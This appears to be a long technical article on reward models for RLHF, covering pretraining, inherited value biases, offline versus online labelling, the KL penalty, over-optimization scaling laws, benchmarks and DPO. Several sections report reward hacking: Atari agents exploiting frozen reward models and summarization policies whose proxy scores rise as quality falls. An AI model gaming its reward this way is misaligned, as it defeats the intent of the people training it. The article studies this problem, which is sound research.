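BERT was far ahead with the small network but came last with the fixed formula. With the small network, it also beat every version of ROUGE. Those versions scored between 0.26 and 0.29, even though they had access to a human-written reference summary and the learned rewards did not. Pretraining had put useful information into BERT's vectors, but measuring the similarity between two vectors was evidently a poor way to extract it.

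Every encoder had some pretraining, so the experiment compares more pretraining with less. The small network on top of BERT was also wider than the others, with 1,024 hidden units instead of 100. Still, width alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 0.15 when there were so few ratings to learn from.

Böhm and colleagues then trained two summarizers on the best reward. One selects sentences from the article, and five people gave its summaries of 30 articles an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems. This summarizer also received a bonus for choosing any of the article's first three sentences, so its performance wasn't due to the learned reward alone. The other summarizer also rephrases the sentences it selects. Replacing its ROUGE reward with the learned one raised its average rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on 20 articles. This is a better test of learned rewards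 because only the reward changed. But the team did not train a policy on the weaker encoders' scores, so nobody knows how much BERT's advantage would have improved the summaries.

### Larger models learned more from the same labels

Stiennon and colleagues measured how a reward model's accuracy depends on its size and the number of labels. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

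At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels raises accuracy by about 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest raises it by about 11. Matching the gain from doubling the model's size would take roughly three times as many labels. These rates are averages and may not hold far beyond the range tested, especially since the 6.7B model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

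Pretraining probably explains much of the benefit of size. Every model in the experiment was a pretrained language model that had already learned to write summaries, and larger models generally learn more from pretraining. If the networks had started from random weights, a model eighty times as large would have had the same 64,000 labels to learn from and more capacity to memorize them. However, the experiment can't separate the benefit of what a large model already knew from the benefit of its size when learning from the labels.

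### Why label counts don't settle the question

Pretraining seems to have helped reward models learn broader tasks from relatively few labels, but label counts can't show how much it helped because too much else changed between projects. The 2017 system needed 5,500 comparisons for one Atari game, GPT-2 learned a style of fiction from 5,000 choices, and InstructGPT learned to judge almost any written request from rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

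The tasks were not equally hard. Ziegler's team used 5,000 labels for cheerful fiction and up to 60,000 for summaries, and pretraining can't explain this twelvefold difference because the backbone was the same. The labels also differed in how much information they could carry. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, a choice among four texts two bits, and a ranking of nine about 18. The 5,000 choices used to train GPT-2's reward model could therefore hold nearly twice as much information as the 5,500 Atari comparisons.

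The losses also differed. An Atari network had to distribute one human judgment across 25 time steps, while a language reward model gives one score to a whole text. The networks grew from perhaps 65,000 parameters to 774 million and then 6 billion. The labelers changed from contractors with a few minutes of practice to people whom OpenAI had screened and trained.

The Atari and text experiments share no common measure of success. The Atari experiments measured game points, which also depend on the algorithm that trains the policy, and the text experiments measured how often people preferred one model's writing to another's. We therefore can't calculate from these results how many labels pretraining saved.

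No published study appears to have trained a language reward model twice on the same comparisons, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, which would show how much pretraining helps. Anyone could run this experiment with the 64,832 summary comparisons that OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers may consider the answer obvious. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) states that "reward models always require pretrained large language models" and cites *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which instead tested an extra stage of training for models that had already learned from text.

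Pretraining almost certainly helps text reward models a great deal. The summaries in OpenAI's dataset add up to a few million words at most, which is very little to learn English from, and a network that hasn't learned English can't detect that a summary has swapped two people's roles. The number of labels pretraining saves is unknown and probably varies by task.

### An extra round of practice on forum votes

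Researchers have a better idea of what the extra stage of training on website votes adds. According to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* showed that this stage helps a reward model learn more from a small set of purpose-made labels, and that binary preferences work better for it than rankings.

But the earlier study had only about 5,000 human preference samples and tested its models on the same kind of data. Wang and colleagues tried the idea on a much larger scale. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, then fine-tuned them on three ordinary preference datasets. The table gives the 72B model's accuracy without and with the Stack Exchange training on four of their tests.

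| Test | 7,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting well-written but wrong or off-topic answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Picking the correct code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Picking the correct answer in mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Predicting what users of a chatbot site preferred | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

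The forum stage generally helped most when there were few labels. With the forum stage and 7,000 labels, the model rejected bad answers more reliably than with 800,000 labels and no forum stage. The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so label count alone doesn't explain why the gains shrank as the number of labels grew.

Training on the forums generalized surprisingly well. In a smaller trial, a 7B model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board did about as well on general preference tests as one trained on the whole site. Larger models and more forum data also weakened the preference for long answers. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when readers had favored the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had favored the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure barely changed while the second slowly rose.

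On subjective tests, such as which of two chatbot answers people prefer, more forum data brought no steady improvement at any model size. Wang and colleagues suspect that length and formatting were having less effect on the model's scores while still swaying some of the judges. When they corrected for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, but more forum data still didn't help, and they left the reason open.

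*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) tried a different extra stage, in which the reward model learns to tell one policy's output from another's. The paper judged reward models by the policies trained with them, and the extra stage improved those policies. It also warned that a reward model can predict preferences well and still be a poor guide for RL. Most of the evidence on pretraining, including the table above, measures how well reward models predict preferences.

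### What a reward model inherits: skill

If pretraining matters, reward models built on different language models should differ even when trained on the same labels. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, using 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained each on the same public dataset, choosing the best learning rate for each, and evaluated it on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of answers.

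At the time, more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench's public ranking used Meta's Llama 3 models. Replacing Llama with the best model of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14%. The scores also correlated with the base models' results on many ordinary tests, often at 0.8 or more. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. But no single test was good at identifying the very best base models.

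Ahrabian and colleagues also compared versions of one 8B Llama model from different stages of its training. A reward model built on the pretrained version scored 72.9, and one built on the supervised fine-tuned version scored 84.2. Further alignment training then lowered the score by 3% to 5%. Nearly all the gain from fine-tuning came from the harder tests. The pretrained version already scored 93.9 on ordinary chat. On pairs designed to mislead, it scored 53.7, barely better than guessing, while the fine-tuned version scored 70.8.

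OpenAI found in 2022 that InstructGPT's reward model did about equally well whether it started from plain GPT-3 or a fine-tuned model. The two results may be compatible, because a reward model with few relevant labels has to rely more on its earlier training. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts and tested on similar prompts, while these models were trained on a much smaller dataset and tested on unfamiliar questions.

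A newer base model does not always make a better reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models improved steadily as their Qwen2.5 backbones grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters. But reward models built on the newer Qwen3 reasoning models consistently did worse than those built on Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The developers guess that training focused on mathematics and code had left the Qwen3 models less suited to judging what people generally like.

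### What a reward model inherits: values

The base model also passes on preferences that no labeler expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the one built on Llama to forms of "Freedom".

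The researchers extended this to ten leading open reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing instead of the greatest. They used a psychologists' list of agency words (success, skill, freedom) and communion words (love, family, friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked about the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized. The ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

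To trace the difference to its source, Christian and colleagues compared the language models directly. RL with a KL penalty of strength β has a known ideal result: the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this means that any two language models define a reward, the one that would turn the first into the second:

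$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a question. Rare tokens cause trouble here. If Llama gives some scrap of punctuation a chance of one in a billion and Gemma one in ten trillion, the logarithm is a large 9.2, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" then came out on top of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models that they tried. The agency and communion pattern also appeared in the plain pretrained versions of the two smaller models they tested, before any instruction tuning.

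They then trained their own reward models on a 3B Llama and a 2B Gemma, using the same labels and settings. On a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped changing. On another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap shrank with more labels, but it took about 100,000 to mostly remove it, which is more than the number of summary comparisons OpenAI had in 2020.

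This is probably because hardly any preference data concerns love and freedom. Labelers say which answer is more helpful or accurate, and many different rankings of one-word answers fit those judgments equally well. The reward model's ranking then depends on tendencies the backbone learned in pretraining. The same generalization let OpenAI's reward model work on news articles after training only on Reddit posts, so a developer can't easily remove these tendencies without losing that benefit.

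The experiment may overstate how persistent the bias is, because Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. A reward model with all its weights free might move further from its base. One-word answers are also limited evidence about values, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers. On the other hand, the figure of 100,000 labels applies to one pair of base models and one kind of value. Reward models built on Qwen favored communion even more than those built on Gemma, and after 100,000 comparisons they still had not converged with either of the others.

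## When can the reward model be held fixed while the policy trains?

RL changes what the policy does, so the policy eventually behaves in ways that no labeler has judged. The reward model still scores that behavior. If the score is too low, the policy learns to avoid the behavior and may miss something good. If the score is too high, the policy learns to do it more often, so training steers the policy toward behavior that the reward model overrates.

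Suppose labelers compared clips in which the table-cleaning robot either carried plates to the sink or left them on the table, and no plate fell in any clip. A reward model can fit all of these labels by giving a high score to an empty table. This works until the robot happens to sweep a plate onto the floor, which earns the same score as carrying it to the sink and takes less time. A few new comparisons would correct the mistake, but only if people are still labeling while the policy trains.

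Developers can collect labels offline, before the policy trains, or online, while it trains. Offline collection is much simpler. The early experiments with games suggested that offline collection did not work, but the later language projects trained each policy against a fixed reward model.

### Frozen rewards in games

Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the labels at the start of training, before the agent had learned much. A program supplied these labels (5,500 for each Atari game), so human labeling errors can't explain the poor results.

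In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, probably because a beginner at Pong loses many points and wins very few, so the early clips contained little evidence about winning. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

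Ibarz and colleagues ran a more demanding test, because they froze reward models that had already worked. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the best run with the full 6,800 labels and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with online labels in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

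Part of the problem was that the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over short periods. For example, if the predicted reward for picking up a key begins just before the agent touches it, the agent could collect that reward repeatedly by hovering next to the key.

The same reward model had worked in the original run because labeling continued as the agent changed. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips and received unfavorable labels. The new agent presumably found other exploits, and no one labeled them. During online training, the score also sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

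Their "online" system kept the reward model fixed for 100,000 steps at a time. With human labelers, new labels arrived about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. So even in these games, a reward model could stay fixed for a while, as long as corrections came before the policy had changed too much.

### Offline labels for text

Ziegler and colleagues compared offline and online labeling on GPT-2. In the offline version, people judged only texts generated by the original model. In the online version, they also judged the policy's current output, and the system paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule. Three quarters of the labels due during training had to be in by the halfway point.

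| Task | Labels for each model | Online model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful fiction | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive fiction | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries, but its table of results gives 64%.)

For style, online labels made no real difference. Untuned GPT-2 already writes both cheerful and gloomy continuations, so labels on its output cover most of what the tuned policy will write. For summaries, online labels seem to have helped, and the paper notes that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

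The size of that advantage is doubtful. Each figure compares a single pair of training runs, and results varied a lot between runs, which may be why doubling the labels seemed to make the Reddit summaries worse. A similar gap on both datasets makes chance less likely. But the judges came from the same pool of labelers, who favored copied sentences, and a policy trained with online labels had more opportunity to learn that preference. On ROUGE, the online model led by almost nothing on Reddit and by 3 points on the news dataset, a lead that Ziegler and colleagues warned might be largely noise.

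Online labeling also caused problems that the win rates don't show. Labeling, reward-model training and policy training all ran together, so a bug in any of them stopped everything, and the team often had to switch to offline training to find it. By the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's answers. Drops in label quality often went unnoticed until a run was over. Low-quality labels also affected the offline models, because the team had expected to need online labels and collected all of its data under the same fast deadlines. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well offline labels would have worked with time for proper checks.

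The batched labeling that Ziegler's team proposed is a compromise, because the reward model stays fixed during each training run but is trained on the new policy's texts between runs. Stiennon and colleagues adopted it and called their setting "offline", but their final reward model was also trained on summaries from policies already trained with RL on earlier reward models. Adding up the sources they list for its training data shows that about 14,700 of 64,700 comparisons, or 23%, included such a summary.

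### What the KL penalty does to the best policy

Between batches, the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move. In Ziegler and colleagues' fiction experiments, it also helped define the task, since labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. A policy the team trained on a sentiment classifier's score without the penalty produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A bonus for varied output, without reference to the starting model, gave similar gibberish.

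A short derivation gives the best policy under this penalty, the formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare Llama with Gemma. For one prompt, let ρ(y) be the starting model's probability of reply y, π(y) the policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence from the starting model. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by e^(r/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

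$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the first formula cancels ρ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so J is largest when π equals π\*.

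Suppose the starting model gives one reply with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 2 respectively. At β = 1, the first reply keeps its weight of 0.9 and the second gets a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 raises the second reply's probability from 0.1 to 0.45. At β = 0.5, its weight is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, and its probability rises to 0.86.

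Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the second reply. At β = 1, that policy would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.3, for a net score of −0.3. The unchanged starting model scores 0.2, and the 45% policy scores 0.49.

We can now add a nonsensical third reply that the starting model would give once in a billion times and that the reward model wrongly scores at 10. At β = 1, the best policy gives this reply with a probability of about 0.00001, so the error is harmless. The probability rises to 7% at β = 0.5 and 82% at β = 0.4. The penalty works well against errors on unlikely text when β is high enough, but below that level a small drop in β can make the wrongly scored reply the most likely one.

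Real projects used much weaker penalties. With Stiennon and colleagues' penalty of 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a summary's weight in the ideal policy by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A policy trained for a limited time may not reach that ideal. In their sentiment experiment, Ziegler and colleagues found that 2 million training episodes left a policy well short of the best reward possible at its distance from the starting model. So some of the restraint usually credited to the penalty probably came from stopping early.

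They also found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances, so for the style tasks they chose a target distance and let the program adjust β by at most 2% at a time. The targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

### Why the starting policy has to be good already

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which helps only if the starting policy already behaves well. GPT-2 could write readable English before people labeled any of its outputs. The 2017 Atari agents started with random weights, so keeping them near their starting point would have kept them playing badly.

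By a rough calculation, such an agent would have to move about 72 nats from random play over a 25-step clip to make a definite choice at every step. The Atari system used by Ibarz and colleagues offers 18 actions, so each definite choice adds log 18 = 2.9 nats. The 6.7B summarization policy moved 14 nats over a whole summary. A penalty strong enough to keep an Atari agent within 14 nats of random play would prevent it from learning the game.

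Ibarz and colleagues first trained their agents to imitate an expert. Later training kept pushing the agents toward the expert's actions, but only in situations the expert had recorded. In Private Eye, the recordings covered only about 11,000 steps, while the agent trained for 50 million. A KL penalty, by contrast, applies to everything the policy produces, including output unlike any recording.

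A competent starting policy also makes offline labels more useful. Labelers comparing clips of random play may never see a point won, but a good language model's drafts give them examples of most of the qualities that matter. We can't separate these explanations by comparing the game and language experiments, because the language projects had a pretrained policy, a KL penalty and a pretrained reward model, and the 2017 agents had none of them.

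### How much optimization is too much?

Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of weakening the penalty. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model and had labelers compare the results with the human reference summaries. The policy ended up 3.8 nats from the supervised model with a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07, and 19 nats with 0.05. They also published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats.

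Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. The final policies stopped at 14 and 18 nats. By then, the reward model had also trained on labeled summaries from the policy at 19 nats, so the final policies did not go much beyond the range of summaries that people had already judged.

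The reward model still withstood optimization better than ROUGE did. The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they chose by ROUGE than when they chose by a reward model.

Tracing such curves in detail with human labelers would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6B reward model instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

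Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from zero at the start, followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The constant a measures the early gain, and b measures how strongly over-optimization sets in. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, it peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. The gain is gone by 16 nats. In RL, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then declines more gradually.

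Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. That is good evidence for the formula's shape over this range. The RL formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

### Why the true score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't produce this decline on their own. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score. A response whose proxy score is 1 point above average then has an expected gold score 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points above average. The expected gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it always rises with it.

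Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline to responses outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are much too long. The researchers had seen this in other experiments.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved results, but training four times on the same labels did not. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. The gold scores of the 1.2B and 6B policies, the only two sizes tested, peaked at almost the same distance.

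The KL penalty was less useful than expected, because runs with and without it had the same gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made a run settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping it early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. The result is consistent with GPT-2 producing gibberish without a penalty, because without a penalty or early stopping, the policy keeps moving away from where it started.

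Distance is also a poor way to compare different methods. RL moved much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, as Stiennon and colleagues had also noticed. A limit in nats that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for another.

The RL formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose developers divide a run into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and fit a new reward model before each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

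$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

Compared with a single round, this adds b · d · log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds, k, adds about 0.69 bd. This would explain why a few large batches could replace continuous labeling. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction and expected it to fail if the rounds became very short.

Their method treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it can't measure the harm from a mistake that labelers share, such as the preference for copied sentences.

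### Later tests of the scaling laws

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. The RL formula fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so their results are stronger evidence for the decline than for the exact formula. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

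The 2022 work left open how far a policy can safely move for a given number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a mathematical answer for a simplified case. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that may move K nats, and whose developers have M comparisons, can then gain at most

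$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a crowd. The best of n random draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log n), so each increase in n helps less than the one before. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the policy can't reliably do better than the best of those. Moving K nats is similar to choosing among e^K responses.

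The allowed distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labeled comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. If every response were relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70B gold reward model and proxies built from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. With noise-free labels, √(log M) had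 a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. The slow growth is therefore well supported, but the square root is less certain.

The theory assumes that a comparison between two responses carries no information about any other response, but developers train reward models to generalize to new text. It also predicts that, with the best possible proxy, the gain levels off as K increases. This explains where improvement stops, but not why real reward models then make the policy worse. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and a model supplied all the labels. The rule has not yet been tested with human labels or a policy trained by RL.

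## Do current systems still use a scalar reward head?

Many current systems still use a scalar reward head, a linear layer added to a pretrained backbone. A model of this kind has the best published results on the main benchmark. But DeepSeek and NVIDIA, which publish their training recipes, have switched to reward models that generate their judgments as text. For part of their RL, they use a program to check the outputs instead of a reward model.

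Scalar reward heads, which output a single number, are still easy to find in recent work. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural norms, adds a randomly initialized linear layer to Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, then trains the whole network with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes an alternative but calls scalar reward models the standard in RLHF.

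The data has changed more than the architecture. The eight models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned from 26 million curated comparisons, about 400 times as many as OpenAI released in 2020. People can't label that many pairs, so human annotators guided language models that did much of the judging. The 1.7B model had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70B model.

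### Scores on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. A separate category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

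The table shows some of the leading results. A "judge" here is a language model that writes its rating or choice as text.

| Model | Type | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | scalar | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | scalar | 78.4 | 50.0 | 77.0 |
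| Claude Opus 4 | judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 |
| Ai2's Llama 3.1 70B reward model | scalar | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 |

An 8B scalar model beat judges many times its size, though Gemini scored 12 points higher in mathematics. Judges took second and third place, although Lambert writes that they tend to trail scalar models on such tests. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how today's strongest language models would do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists the benchmark as not saturated.

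A reward model with a high benchmark score is usually good at choosing among answers, but may be nearly useless for training a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and the quality of the picks correlated strongly with the benchmark score (0.87). They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies by PPO. Suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models barely helped, because they were built on a different base model from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a top model's recipe instead of downloading the model.

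### What developers have disclosed

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models. Simple programs check the answers to tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy itself scores outputs against written rubrics, and RL trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this works with only a small set of human annotations.

In 2019, Ziegler's team tried and failed to make one network both write and score. DeepSeek's version has an advantage because the model writes its judgments as text, so it needs no separate output layer. But a model that judges its own work may overlook the mistakes it makes.

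NVIDIA keeps the judge separate. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to compare answers, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses a judge built on that model. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes an 8B judge that the online retailer Shopee trained and froze before RL. When a reference answer is available, the policy gets a reward of 1 if the judge rates its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

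These disclosures don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use for their current models. OpenAI and Anthropic described scalar heads in 2022, but those descriptions are weak evidence about models released this autumn. There isn't enough evidence to assume either that they have kept the design or that they have followed DeepSeek.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no separate reward model. It uses the reward implied by the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. This implicit reward is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term shared by all replies to the prompt, where π is the policy and π_ref is the frozen reference model, usually the one the policy started from. The shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry rule, which leaves a loss that depends only on the two language models:

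$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred reply about 148 (e⁵) times more likely than it was under the reference model, and the rejected reply about 148 times less likely. Without the shared term, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, the same as for a reward model that scores two clips one point apart.

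DPO still learns from comparisons, but it trains the policy on them directly instead of training a separate reward model. The pretrained policy takes the place of the backbone, and no layer starts from random weights. DPO also needs less computation than PPO because it uses two networks during training instead of four and, in its basic version, trains on existing replies instead of generating new ones.

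A DPO policy's implicit reward can also score new replies. Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, tested DPO policies this way alongside ordinary reward models. Three of the five best models in its first results were DPO policies.

In the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, the starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and training it with DPO raised the average to 60.3. PPO with a decent, well-matched reward model usually scored about the same as DPO, and the best PPO policy scored higher.

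Some developers have since brought the separate reward model back. In online DPO, the current policy writes two new replies to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy. This provides labels for new behavior that the old labels don't cover, but the policy can now exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Reward models that write

A generative reward model keeps the next-token layer that a reward head replaces. It usually reads a request and two replies, then writes "A" or "B". In the simplest form, training minimizes −log P(label), where P(label) is the probability the model gives to the letter of the reply people preferred.

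This is closer to a reward head than it looks. A language model scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the backbone's vector **h**. If **u**_A and **u**_B are the weights for the two letters, then

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (\mathbf{u}_A - \mathbf{u}_B) \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

which has the same form as the reward head's **w** · **h**. One difference is that these weights come from pretraining instead of a random draw. The other is that the network reads both replies together, so it can check one against the other. Its verdict also doesn't have to be a difference between two separate scores, so a judge's preferences can run in a circle.

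More elaborate judge models generate written reasoning before a verdict. DeepSeek-GRM (2025) generated its own principles and critiques and combined several judgments. Developers usually train such models with RL because they can check whether a verdict is correct but have no reference reasoning for the model to imitate.

NVIDIA's judge scores each of two replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second reply is far better). Its training reward is the negative of the sum of its errors on these three scores, minus 10 if the verdict is badly formatted. For example, if the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the judge outputs 4, 3 and 3, its reward is −2.

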